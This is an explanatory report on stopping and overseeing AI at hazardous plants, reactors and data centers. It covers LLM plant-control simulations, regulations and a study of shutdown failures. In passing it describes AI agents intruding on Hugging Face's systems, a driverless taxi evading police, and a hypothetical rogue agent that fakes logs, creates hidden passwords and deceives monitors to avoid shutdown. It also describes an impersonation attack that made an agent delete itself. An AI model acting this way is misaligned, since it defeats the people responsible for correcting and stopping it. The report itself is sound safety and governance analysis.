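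Operators should be allowed to override protective actions in some cases, because those actions can do harm. The firewater pump at Buncefield, for example, probably ignited the vapor. The NRC bulletin allowed operators to override a safety system if its continued operation would make the plant unsafe, for example by threatening the reactor vessel. Before canceling a protective action, a crew should have at least two independent readings that show it is causing danger, and another way to provide the same protection. The override should stay visible on the main display and expire unless someone renews it.

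### A stop that does not use the suspect software

A stop button may do nothing if it only sends a request to the computer that has failed. At Buncefield, the red emergency "stop" button on the supervisors' screen was meant to close the tank valves, but nobody had ever connected it, and several supervisors did not know this. To stop the pipeline feeding Tank 912, they would have had to telephone another terminal or have someone use a manual call point on a neighboring company's site. The only other way was their own site's switch, which was disabled.

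Perez notes that ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machinery, requires a stop that a single human action can trigger and that overrides all other functions. In a process plant, a hardwired button can do this by cutting the power to valves that spring to their safe positions when they lose it. The signal doesn't pass through the control system or the programmable safety controllers, so software errors or malware in them can't block it. The button must not cut the power to equipment that the safe state depends on, such as the example reactor's pump and stirrer.

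Salem shows how much a manual trip can help even when it is only partly independent of the automatic system. The automatic signal worked through one device on each breaker, which had become worn and sticky. The manual trip also used a second device, and that one opened the breakers. But both devices acted on the same breakers, so if a breaker had jammed, neither the operator nor the automatic system could have opened it. The NRC later required the automatic signal to operate both devices on reactors of this type.

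A site can find a button that doesn't work only by testing the whole path, from the operator pressing it to the valve moving. Buncefield's contractor never tested the on-screen button. The best time for a full test is during a planned shutdown, when the plant has to stop anyway.

### Losing both view and control

Operators lose their view of the process when the screens go blank, freeze or show false data, and they lose control when their commands no longer reach the equipment. The plant may run steadily for a while if the local controllers still work and hold their last targets, but the operators cannot notice or correct the next disturbance.

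Operators in this position can't diagnose the fault from the console, so waiting for a diagnosis gains them little. The site should decide in advance how long the plant may run without a trustworthy display. The limit depends on how quickly the process can become dangerous, and might be a few minutes for a reactor with an exothermic reaction or an hour for a tank that only stores liquid. When the time is up, the crew uses the independent stop. Outside operators then read gauges on the equipment and report by radio whether the valves have moved and the pressure is falling, because the control room can't rely on its displays to confirm that the stop worked.

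Operators can keep some systems running by hand. In December 2015, hackers took over the controls of three electricity companies in Ukraine and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Staff drove to the substations and manually restored power within hours. A substation switch has two positions, and leaving it open for an hour rarely endangers anyone nearby. A refinery has hundreds of control loops that affect one another, so a crew that has lost its screens would rarely have enough people to run it by hand.

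Drills should include shutting down with the screens off, using only the hardwired stop, the local gauges and the radio. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) warns that reliance on AI, like reliance on earlier automation, can erode the skills operators need to do this. An AI adviser wouldn't help in such a drill if it took its data from the same sensors and network as the screens.

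## How well does AI handle a plant in trouble?

Gas, chemical and nuclear plants already use AI in daily work, but the companies involved have published little about how it behaves when equipment fails. Most of the evidence comes from two 2026 simulation studies in which language models tried to keep a failing plant running.

### AI at working sites

AI directly controls part of the process at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa (2025), the supplier, announced that several AI agents were running the unit that uses a liquid called amine to strip acid gases from natural gas. The agents had learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning) in a simulator of the plant. Engineers introduced them in three phases and connected them to the existing control system so that its safety functions still applied. According to Engineer Live's *AI agency*, a trade article that closely follows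 the supplier's account, the plant's interlocks stayed fully intact.

Yokogawa reported that the unit used 10 to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less power, and that operators intervened by hand much less often. These are a supplier's figures from an evaluation that was still under way, and they measure efficiency. Neither account describes a fault in the live plant. Operators who intervene less often also get less of the practice they need for taking over.

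The Texas company ControlRooms sells chemical and energy producers four AI agents that inform people and, according to the company, do not change the process. One looks for unusual patterns across thousands of instruments before ordinary alarms sound, and another suggests what to do about them. The other two record operators' observations and draft summaries for the next shift. In a September 2026 press release, published by Chemical Online as *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*, the company claimed that its system was in use at more than 30 plants. It cited financial benefits but gave no rates of false alarms, missed faults or wrong advice.

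American nuclear plants use AI mainly for documents. IEEE Spectrum reported in October 2026 that nearly all of the 94 US reactors had received an offer of AI tools that year and that most had accepted, according to Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). One of these tools is the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, which the company Atomic Canyon launched in August. It helps staff search huge collections of documents, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026). A troubleshooting feature was due for a pilot later in the year, iGrow News' *Atomic Canyon’s NIVA Reaches Fleetwide Deployment* (2026) reported. Argonne National Laboratory has gone further toward diagnosis with PRO-AID, a tool that identifies faults for reactor operators. In 2025, it was planning to offer the tool to new plants and some older ones, according to Slashdot's *Can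 AI Help Manage Nuclear Reactors?*

Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, does not expect AI to make operating decisions at nuclear plants even in the long term, according to IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入 AI*, a Chinese summary of the IEEE Spectrum report. Some US officials may be more ambitious. The AI Now Institute's *Atoms for Algorithms* quotes Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's head AI scientist, criticizing Department of Energy slides that she said envisaged eliminating human intervention.

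### A language model on a simulated chemical plant

Alhazmi, who works at the chemical company SABIC, tested language models on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated plant that researchers have used since 1993 to compare control methods. The plant has a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor and a stripping column, and it provides 41 measurements. It is unstable without control. It shuts down automatically if the reactor reaches 3,000 kilopascals or 175 °C, or if a vessel becomes too full or too empty.

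An expert had designed two extra control functions for this plant. One corrects the mix of reactants, and the other cuts production as the plant approaches a limit. Alhazmi switched both off to create a basic version of the plant, and the AI could switch them back on.

The test had 13 scenarios. In five, basic control could handle the disturbance, so the AI should have left the plant alone. In another five, the disturbance always led to a trip under basic control. The last three required a change in the product that basic control could not deliver. Alhazmi ran each scenario with three different patterns of measurement noise, for a total of 39 runs of up to 48 simulated hours each.

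Software called the model when a new alarm sounded and at regular checks, up to 12 times a run. The model received a summary of the alarms, the trends and the estimated time until each limit. It could try an idea in a simulation before choosing one diagnosis from a list of 12 and one action. It could change one of nine setpoints, use one of the two extra functions, start one of four prepared procedures (such as halving production) or order a shutdown.

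The validator, the conventional program that checked each action, rejected changes that were too large or too frequent. For a setpoint change or an extra function, it also simulated the next six hours and rejected the action if it would cause a trip that doing nothing would avoid. The model could revise a rejected action once.

| Arrangement | Runs kept within limits, of 39 | AI cost per run |
|---|---:|---:|
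| Basic control | 24 | none |
| Basic control with both expert functions on | 39 | none |
| Claude Sonnet-5, high reasoning effort | 39 | $2.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 | $0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, low reasoning effort | 38 | $1.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 | $0.67 |

Under basic control, the plant tripped in all 15 runs of the five dangerous scenarios. Sonnet-5 at high effort prevented all of those trips and identified the cause each time. A run counted as correctly diagnosed if any of the model's successive diagnoses was right, and accuracy across the whole test was lower when only the last one counted. In the dangerous scenarios, the model was also more cautious than the expert control, feeding in about 19% less of one reactant and keeping the pressure slightly further from the limit.

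Three of the 156 runs with AI ended in a trip. In one, Sonnet-5 at low effort misdiagnosed a problem with the mix of reactants as a sticking valve. In another, GLM-5.2 mistook a harmless disturbance for several simultaneous faults, and its corrections emptied a vessel. In the third, GLM-5.2 first made the right diagnosis, then switched to a wrong one and overfilled a vessel while responding to it.

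The validator failed to prevent these trips because it checked each action separately, and in the two GLM-5.2 runs the harm came from a series of individually acceptable steps. Its simulation also left out the actual disturbance, so it could predict that an unsafe action was safe.

In the scenarios where the AI should have done nothing, it acted in 42 of 60 runs, and only one of those runs ended in a trip. At a real plant, an operator who had to approve each change would see many needless but harmless proposals and might start approving them without much thought.

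### What the perfect scores leave open

Simple fixed rules kept the plant running as well as the AI did. They cut production when the pressure became critical, switched on the expert functions when alarms persisted, and adjusted setpoints when a vessel level was wrong. But they identified the cause in only two of the 15 dangerous runs. Alhazmi acknowledges that the demonstrated benefit of the AI's reasoning is its diagnosis. Diagnosis can still matter, because a crew needs to know what to repair, and a fixed rule may fail when two faults with similar symptoms need different responses. But every abnormal situation in the test had a prepared remedy.

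Alhazmi repeated the test with Sonnet-5 at high effort and no validator, and the model again kept the plant within limits in all 39 runs. This indicates that the model chose good actions itself rather than relying on the validator to filter out bad ones. In the main test of this model, the simulation check never rejected anything. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how much protection a validator adds.

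Thirty-nine successes are too few to show that an AI has the reliability expected of a protective system. An AI that failed in one abnormal situation out of 14 would still have about a 6% chance of passing 39 independent runs. Showing with similar confidence that it fails less than once in 100 would take about 300 independent runs without a failure. The actual evidence is weaker than 39 independent runs because it covers only 13 different scenarios.

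The Tennessee Eastman process is also unusually familiar, because researchers have published its disturbances and control strategies for decades. The models may have seen some of that work in training. Alhazmi added no faulty sensors, so the AI never faced a stuck gauge like the one at Buncefield. The pace was slower than in many accidents. In one dangerous scenario, the plant ran under basic control for about six hours before it tripped. The simulation allowed three minutes for each AI decision, however long the model actually took.

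The results provide almost no evidence about how well AI judges when to shut a plant down. Alhazmi counted an orderly shutdown as a failure, like a trip. This was reasonable for these scenarios, because the expert control could recover from every dangerous one, but it meant that a shutdown was never the right answer. The instructions also ruled out a shutdown over a reading that the model expected to peak below the limit. No model ordered a shutdown in any run.

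The same scoring could rank a dangerous system above a safer one. Suppose that five of 100 abnormal situations will end in an explosion unless someone stops the plant, because the automatic trip has failed. One AI never stops the plant and recovers from the other 95 situations, so it scores 95%. A second AI stops the plant 15 times, including all five times when an explosion would have followed, and scores 85%. If a shutdown costs $1 million and an explosion costs $500 million, the first AI causes losses of $2.5 billion and the second only $15 million. A fair test would need situations that the AI cannot recover from, and a score that counts the cost of both unnecessary shutdowns and missed ones.

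The simulation also did not include workers, buildings or neighbors, so it could not test a decision to evacuate. The estimated time to each limit can be too long for planning an evacuation, because it assumes that the current trend continues in a straight line, and a runaway reaction accelerates. Suppose our example reactor has lost all cooling at 90 °C, is warming by 1 °C a minute, and will burst at 120 °C. A straight-line estimate gives 30 minutes, but if the rate of warming doubles with every 10 °C, the vessel bursts in less than 13. A supervisor who relied on the first figure could send people out on foot without enough time to reach safety.

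### Faults and failed recoveries in OperAItor

Vyas and Mercangöz used a harder set of faults in OperAItor. Their simulated plant makes acetone in a reactor and purifies it in a distillation column. Half of their 20 scenarios had one fault, and the rest had two or three. The faults included stopped pumps, a leaking drum, a heater stuck on high, a biased pressure sensor and a loss of cooling.

Statistical software detected that the plant was behaving abnormally. Other software, or in some runs a language model, suggested likely faults, and the system looked up related equipment and possible remedies. A language model then proposed up to three commands, such as changing a setpoint, reducing production or starting a standby pump. The AI could not bypass the safety functions. These used the simulated plant's true state, so the trips were unaffected by the biased sensor that could mislead the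 AI. Real safety systems depend on their own sensors, which can fail.

The researchers compared five ways of checking a proposal. The simplest checked only whether the plant could carry out the commands. The second used another call to the same language model to judge the proposal. The third simulated the next 30 minutes. The fourth applied fixed rules about evidence, authority and procedure, and the fifth added a simulation to those rules.

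Without AI, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20 scenarios. The table shows the number of stops with AI. In the first row, GPT-5 nano could make a new decision every five minutes while the fault lasted. In the other rows, the software called the model only when certain new events occurred.

| Model | Basic check | AI judge | Simulation | Rules | Rules and simulation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
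| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

The AI often prevented a stop when there was a direct remedy, such as starting a standby pump. No method of checking was best for every model. The fixed rules helped the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, the most, possibly because filling in a structured record guided it toward a usable command. The AI judge made results worse in two of the five rows. It was the same model that made the proposal, so it could repeat the same mistake. Each combination ran only once per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops may be chance.

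Some of the AI's actions caused harm. When the drum that collects liquid from the column was leaking, GPT-5 nano lowered the target for the drum's level, so the control system drew off more liquid. The plant tripped about 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with about 36 minutes without AI. In another scenario, a hydrogen vent gradually lost capacity. The AI's repeated changes kept the plant running longer than it would otherwise have run, but upset the balance between the reactor and the column. The drum ran too low, and the plant tripped after the vent fault had ended.

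More information did not reliably prevent such errors. In a small follow-up on scenarios that GPT-5 nano had failed, the researchers supplied an operating manual and descriptions of how the plant behaves. They also tried the larger GPT-5 mini. In several trials, both models kept trying to send more liquid from the drum back to the column while the drum was emptying. All these models were much weaker than the best ones available by late 2026, so the failure rates probably overstate how often a leading model would fail.

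The simulated clock stopped while the AI was deciding, so a slow decision did not count against it. After one pump failed, the plant had about seven minutes before it stopped. In a separate test of the same fault, the monitoring software took two minutes to confirm it, which would leave about five minutes for a decision. Mistral 7B with the simulation check averaged nearly seven minutes per decision, so its answer could have come too late on a running plant. GPT-5 nano with only the basic check took about eight seconds.

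In the four scenarios with a loss of condenser cooling, the researchers found no single permitted action that could keep the plant within its limits. A controlled shutdown or a call for help might have been the sensible response, but the AI had no shutdown command, and a stopped plant counted as a bad outcome. OperAItor therefore offers no more evidence than Alhazmi's study about whether an AI can judge when to give up on a recovery.

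### Operators with an AI adviser

Neither simulation included a human operator. The closest evidence is the formaldehyde plant experiment by Amazu and colleagues, in which students with an AI adviser recovered faster from simple faults but still usually failed in an alarm flood. Reading advice takes time and attention that operators also need for the alarms. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) similarly argue in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that a stream of AI alerts can overload operators, but they did not test this.

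Unlike the formaldehyde experiment, an older one was designed to test wrong advice, though with a much simpler aid. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges during a simulated flight, some with a computer that pointed out events and recommended responses. Students with the computer noticed 59% of the events it failed to mention, compared with 97% for students without it. Those with the computer also followed its recommendations about two-thirds of the time when accurate gauges contradicted them. A modern language model can explain its reasoning, which might help an experienced operator spot a mistake or might make the mistake more convincing. An experiment could test this by giving trained operators a plausible wrong diagnosis in some runs and recording how long they took to reject it.

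Whether an adviser helps depends on how often it is right and how well people would do without it. Let *h* be an operator's chance of success alone, *g* the chance with correct advice, *w* the chance with wrong advice, and *a* the share of advice that is correct. The adviser improves the operator's chances when

*a* > (*h* − *w*) / (*g* − *w*).

Suppose an operator facing a confusing fault succeeds 50% of the time alone, 80% with correct advice and 20% with wrong advice. An AI adviser then has to be right more than half the time to improve the operator's odds. For a familiar fault, the figures might be 95%, 98% and 60%, and the adviser would have to be right more than 92% of the time. The same tool could therefore help with confusing faults but do harm with familiar ones, where the operator has little to gain from advice.

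In OperAItor, GPT-5 mini ranked a true fault first in 18 of the 20 scenarios, GPT-5 nano in 15 and a simple non-AI method in 14. All three ranked a true fault in their top three every time. This favors an adviser that lists a few possible causes, each with a check that could rule it out, over one that gives a single answer. Vyas and Mercangöz had their diagnosis model propose such checks. In a fast emergency, the operator may have time for only one check.

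### Handing over the abnormal situation

The case for letting AI handle abnormal situations starts with Bainbridge's point that people are badly placed to do it. A language model can process all the measurements in seconds, costs little, and does not get tired. It also can't lose a bonus or be reprimanded, but if the site instructs it to protect production, it could delay a shutdown just as an operator with those worries might. The instructions for the model in Alhazmi's study ranked safety first and production lower.

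Requiring a person to approve each action can cancel out the benefit of the AI's speed. If a standby pump has to start within five minutes and the operator is busy with another alarm, waiting for approval may cause a trip that the AI could have prevented.

Sharma and Pursiainen argue for keeping people in charge because AI copes well with variation that resembles its training data but can become unpredictable when failures spread in ways nobody anticipated. They would let AI act alone where people are physically too slow, such as when balancing a power grid within milliseconds. They want a person to approve decisions with serious consequences before AI acts, and they want people to set the goals and limits in a crisis. They accept that stress and too much information also impair human judgment.

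This division is hard to apply to a runaway reaction, which is both very dangerous and very fast. A conventional trip is better there than an AI or an approval step. The argument for the division is more persuasive in slower and stranger situations, particularly when the instruments may be wrong and an AI would rely on the same false measurements. People can also look, listen and phone someone. At Philadelphia, the console operator dumped the acid after a colleague who had seen the fire called on the radio.

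The evidence so far supports letting AI take a limited set of recovery actions, such as starting a standby pump or reducing production, at a plant whose trips work independently of it. The site still needs to test the AI on the site's own equipment, including how it responds to false readings. The 2026 experiments provide no basis for letting AI decide that a plant is safe to keep running or that people can stay nearby.

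A person who takes over from an AI may also face a harder problem than the original fault. By the time GLM-5.2 emptied the vessel, it had switched on both extra control functions, cut production and moved several setpoints. An operator called in then would have had to work out which changes to undo. The control room therefore needs a running list of every change the AI has made, with the earlier settings, and the AI should hand over while there is still time to read it.

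## Who may stop an AI system that runs a site?

Stopping an AI system is different from stopping the plant it runs. Suppose an AI supervisory layer has raised the example reactor's target temperature from 80 to 88 °C. If the console operator disconnects the AI, the control loop keeps holding the reactor at 88 °C, the last target it received. If the operator shuts down the reactor instead, the AI may still have permission to change the cooling that the reactor needs afterward. The operator may have to do both, but the site may have given the authority for each to different people.

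Perez poses four questions about any power to stop a system. What can be stopped, and could stopping it do harm? Who may order the stop? What evidence justifies it? Whose knowledge counts? Existing rules for AI answer only some of these questions. At the example plant, the console operator might be allowed to withdraw the AI's access to setpoints at any time without giving a reason, and a trip might withdraw it automatically. If an outside operator reports that a pump sounds wrong, the control room might have to treat that as seriously as a reading on the screen.

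### Guidance for industrial control systems

In December 2025, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued guidance on AI in industrial control systems together with agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. Its firmest advice is that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems. Its milder advice on control in general is that companies should limit active control by AI without a human in the loop and involve operators and engineers in critical decisions, because an AI acting directly on equipment can make a problem worse before operators notice.

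The guidance is more specific about fallbacks. Any process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, and the company should decide in advance how poor the AI's performance must be before that happens. Incident plans should cover AI failures and explain how to bypass or replace the AI. Contracts should let the plant's own staff switch off AI features, and suppliers should disclose any sign that the AI can give bad advice. Logs should record the AI's actions under a separate identity so investigators can tell them from a person's.

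CISA and its partners also favor sending data out of the plant's control network to the AI without giving the AI a permanent connection back in. An AI connected this way can only give advice, so the operator can stop it from affecting the plant by ignoring that advice.

The guidance is voluntary, and it does not specify who at a site may bypass the AI or what evidence they need. Requiring human approval also doesn't settle what should happen when the human doesn't answer. A reactor could be left heating up if silence counts as a refusal, but counting it as consent would make the approval step meaningless. For a fast reaction, the conventional trip has to act at its limit however silence is treated.

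### Europe's stop requirement

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure, so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". The supplier must build in this ability, and the company using the system must assign people to oversee it. Perez points out that the Act does not define a safe state or settle who may order a halt, on what evidence, or with what expertise.

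The missing definition matters at a process plant because an AI can halt exactly as designed and leave a reactor at 88 °C. Halting an AI that sorts job applications leaves no such process running. A stop button for the example reactor would have to do more than halt the AI. It could restore the last setpoints a person had approved, or start an emergency shutdown if conditions had changed too much for those setpoints to be safe.

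A company must also suspend its use of a high-risk system if it has reason to think the system may present a risk even when staff follow the supplier's instructions. The company makes that judgment itself, often with little information beyond what the supplier provides. Public authorities can order a system off the market, but Perez notes that none of them is allowed to use the stop function that Article 14 requires. Suppliers have two to 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on its type, so a report may help other sites but will come too late to help the site where the incident happened.

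Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to take effect in August 2026 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed this to December 2, 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as some pressure equipment, the date is now August 2, 2028. The Act's list does not mention chemical plants, so Article 14 may never apply to an AI that adjusts a reactor's setpoints unless the AI counts as a safety component of a regulated product.

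### Reactors with nobody on site

American nuclear rules are clearer about who may stop the process. The NRC affirmed Part 53, an optional licensing route for commercial reactors, on March 25, 2026, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). Under Part 53, licensed operators must have access to engineering expertise and be able to start a reactor shutdown immediately from their location, which need not be next to the reactor.

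This rule covers the reactor, not any AI that helps run it. The fuel still needs cooling after a shutdown, so an operator who distrusts the AI also needs a way to take the cooling equipment out of its control. A remote command also depends on a communication link. Designers can have the reactor shut itself down if the link fails for a set time, though some of those shutdowns will be needless. Perez quotes a similar railway rule from 1898. If drivers heard a warning detonator on the track and no signal followed, they had to treat the absence of a signal as a danger signal.

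A newer proposal would go further for microreactors and other reactors whose accidents would have similarly small consequences. NRC's *Proposed Part 57* would let applicants design for remote or autonomous operation and would adjust staffing to match operators' smaller role. Companies could also write their own fitness-for-duty programs if safety did not depend on an operator's actions.

The proposal relies on limiting the size of an accident. The National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* explains that an applicant would have to show that an accident would cause a dose of no more than 1 rem (10 millisieverts) at the site boundary, which is the bottom of the range at which federal guidance recommends evacuation or sheltering. The reactor could contain at most 10 metric tons of uranium, plutonium and thorium. These limits are a good reason to worry less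 about neighbors if nobody stops the reactor in time, but they give less assurance about the safety of workers inside the boundary.

The NRC's Part 57 appears to have still been a proposal in early December 2026. Comments closed on June 15, and an executive order required a final rule by November 23, according to the NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026). In October, the agency finalized a different rule, which it called the first major change to its reactor regulations since the order, FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reported. On November 23, the agency published two notices on other subjects, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026).

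A newsletter article, *NRC Part 57*, interprets the proposal as allowing, in theory, one licensed operator to run a fleet of microreactors remotely. The NRC summary does not specify a ratio of operators to reactors, and the agency asked for comments on remote and autonomous operation.

Whether one person can safely oversee several reactors depends on whether their problems occur separately. Suppose an operator oversees ten reactors, and each has one abnormal situation a year that takes an hour to resolve. If these situations are independent, the chance that any one of them overlaps with trouble at another reactor is about one in 500. But a faulty software update could affect all ten reactors at once. If the operator needs five minutes to assess each reactor, the last one waits 45 minutes. Having one operator is acceptable only if every reactor can stay safe unattended for at least that long.

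A single command that shut down all ten reactors would remove the wait, but one mistake or one stolen password could then cut off power to every customer. The operator could have this command for emergencies if each reactor also had a local way to restart safely and its customers had backup power.

### How often anyone stops an AI system

Perez examined what happened when AI systems caused harm, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported harms and near misses that contained 1,480 incidents in May 2026. Perez used 80 incidents to develop the method and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately code the other 1,400 from the same reports. Perez excluded incidents in which AI played only an incidental part, which left 1,213. For each of these, the models recorded what, if anything, had stopped the system and whether stopping it would have been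 feasible. Perez resolved their disagreements using rules registered beforehand, and personally decided the disputed cases that involved autonomous systems or physical harm.

Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 incidents, or about 80%. In the other 241, companies withdrew or suspended their own systems in 76 cases, regulators or other officials ordered the stop in 58, and courts ordered it in 41. Platforms or cloud providers cut off the system in 34 cases, and a technical cutoff inside the system stopped it in the remaining 32.

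In 340 of the 972 incidents in which nobody stopped the system, someone could have done so with the means available. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but either the technology or the legal authority was missing. Authority was missing in 506 of these, but in the 64 cases involving physical harm, the technology was usually what was missing (51 cases). The physical harm cases are more relevant to a hazardous site, although they still come from quite different settings. Of the 51, 18 involved chatbots, mostly over self-harm or medical advice, and 24 involved vehicles or robots.

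People stopped the system in 32% of incidents involving autonomous systems, compared with 18% of those involving simpler ones. Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that seemed to resist being stopped. In one, a driverless taxi pulled away from a police officer in San Francisco.

The 80% figure partly measures how quickly harm happens, because the coding counted a stop only if it interrupted the harm. When a security robot hit a small child in a shopping mall in 2016, the mall took its robots out of service within days, but the coding recorded no stop because the collision was already over. By the same rule, a reactor explosion would count as having no stop even if the crew shut down the rest of the plant a minute later. Stops that prevent harm without attracting notice are also less likely to reach the database. For both reasons, the figure does not mean that people lose control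 of four out of five dangerous AI systems.

The coding was also uncertain. The two models agreed in 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system and in 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Because most incidents had no stop, chance alone would have produced about 63% agreement on the first question. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed and changed five. The finding that authority was usually missing depends heavily on deepfakes and similar content, which the method classified as a legal gap.

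Perez also surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system or service, or to be able to stop one. Only three of these, the EU's AI Act, a Korean law and a Vietnamese law, provide for stopping a system in operation. The other four provide for cutting off a service or withdrawing a license. The safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI provide for delaying the development or release of a model, but not for halting one already in use.

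The Korean law lets the head of any central government agency demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people. This gives agencies a clear reason to act, but none has the lead, so each may wait for another. Vietnam's more complete law requires developers and suppliers to respond to a serious incident by fixing, suspending or recalling the system, and it lets state agencies order a suspension themselves. However, agencies can use that power only once there is a serious incident, when people may already be hurt.

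The survey left out laws on existing activities that now use AI. A California refinery still has a qualified operator who may order a shutdown, whatever software runs the unit. The legal gap at a conventional plant is therefore narrower than seven out of 40 suggests. It is wider at a data center, where the dangerous process may be the AI itself.

### A data center as the site

An AI agent consists of a model, which produces instructions, and a program that carries them out. The developer trained the model and often runs it on its own or rented servers. The deployer, the company that uses the agent, usually controls the program and gives it passwords and access to other systems. A cloud company or data center may own the machines, and a utility supplies the power. Perez identifies six places to stop such a system, but a stop at any one of them can leave part of the system intact.

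| Where to stop it | Who usually controls this | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Developer | Instructions it has already issued |
| The program's access to tools | Deployer | The program, through another tool or route |
| The server running the program | Deployer or cloud company | The program, after a restart elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | Developer | The program and the commands it has sent |
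| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Chips already in use, if the only control is on sales |
| The power supply | Utility or data center | Effects on other systems |

Suppose the AI that changed the example reactor's target temperature runs in a data center 1,000 km away. The developer can stop the model from answering, but a command already on its way may still reach the plant. The deployer can cancel the agent's password, but this won't lock the agent out if it has another. The data center can switch off the server, but the reactor's target stays at 88 °C until someone at the plant changes it. Perez found no law in force that provides for stopping the servers, processors or power supply, and none that coordinates a halt at several places.

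An organization can stop an AI incident without knowing its source, as happened in July 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was testing intruded on the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, according to Perez.

Hugging Face could protect its own systems straight away, but it could not have shut down the agents. OpenAI controlled the agents but took days to connect them to the intrusion. If Hugging Face had been able to stop an attack only by asking the responsible company to act, it would first have had to identify that company. A plant should likewise be able to cut an AI's connection at its own end, without proving who or what is behind a suspicious command.

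### Why cutting the power would be slow

In the Brown University paper *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) concluded that US authorities could not legally cut the electricity to an AI system fast enough, although doing so seems to avoid the problem of passwords and programs. They treat it as the last of six steps. The first five are to detect the problem, cancel the system's passwords or disconnect it voluntarily, have the developer shut down the model, have the data center's operator shut down the facility, and compel network companies to disconnect it.

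They illustrate the difficulty with an imaginary firm that adapts a licensed model for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented equipment. The agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and extorts money from them. The developer can't shut the agent down because the license gives the developer no control over the adapted version. The deployer sees nothing wrong because the agent sends it false logs. Nobody can cancel all the agent's passwords because the agent has created some that are not on any list.

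Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an order to cut the power could fail. One is that the agent may be hard to locate. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so the agent could be running at sites that are smaller, more numerous and harder to spot than those that could have trained it. Backup power could also defeat the order. In two recent events, data centers that had lost their grid connection kept running on their own supply. How an order would work is also legally and institutionally uncertain. If private companies do not cooperate, Colgan and colleagues expect the realistic option to be going through the courts, which takes time.

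Backup generators and batteries, which keep a reactor's cooling pump running during a blackout, also make a data center hard to switch off. If the site has enough diesel for 48 hours, its servers can run that long after the utility disconnects it, or longer if a fuel truck arrives. To stop them sooner, someone has to shut down the generators and isolate the batteries, which requires getting the operator's cooperation or sending people inside. This also cuts service to every other customer with servers in the building, which may include a hospital.

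The earlier steps may also fail together. An AI that resists control could deceive the people who monitor it, create extra passwords and persuade managers to wait. Colgan and colleagues therefore argue that several steps could fail at once without a run of bad luck. Engineers look for the same weakness in a plant's protective layers, where a single cause can disable several of them.

The paper analyzes law and institutions and does not test a shutdown. It considers a moderately dangerous system at a known place, because officials facing a national catastrophe might disregard the legal obstacles. It acknowledges that cutting power would probably not work against an agent that could move to other computers faster than authorities could find it. Its conclusion is therefore strongest when the system can be stopped by disconnecting one building and there is enough time for a legal dispute.

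The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would address part of the problem. It would require large developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it after a defined incident. Perez notes that the bill would not cover the companies that supply servers, chips or electricity, and proposes an emergency authority over companies that provide computing. Orders would have to name the activity to be stopped, give reasons and expire unless officials renewed them. This authority would shorten the legal argument, but officials would still have to find the building where the system was running.

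### A button for everyone or for a few

Perez would require AI-controlled equipment to have a clearly marked manual stop that anyone present can use. The person who sees the danger may not have a password, or time to find someone who does. Perez gives the example of a child alone in a kitchen where an AI has let the oven overheat.

Letting anyone issue a stop command is riskier over a network, because a remote command could come from anywhere, while someone at the equipment has at least had to get into the room. In one case that Perez describes, a stranger changed his display name to match that of an AI agent's owner, and the agent followed his instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrative privileges. Remote stops therefore need a check on who is sending them that does not depend on the AI's own judgment.

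At a process plant, wrongful stops cost far less if the stop button only disconnects the AI than if it shuts down the process. Suppose 200 people work at the site and each presses the button by mistake once in 20 years, which makes ten wrongful stops a year. If the plant can run safely on conventional control and each disconnection costs $10,000 in lost efficiency, these stops cost $100,000 a year. If each press shuts down the process at a cost of $1 million, they cost $10 million a year. With an explosion valued at $500 million, the shutdown button is worth its cost only if it prevents at least one explosion every 50 years that the operators would not have prevented, compared with one every 5,000 years for the button that disconnects the AI. These figures leave out any danger from restarts.

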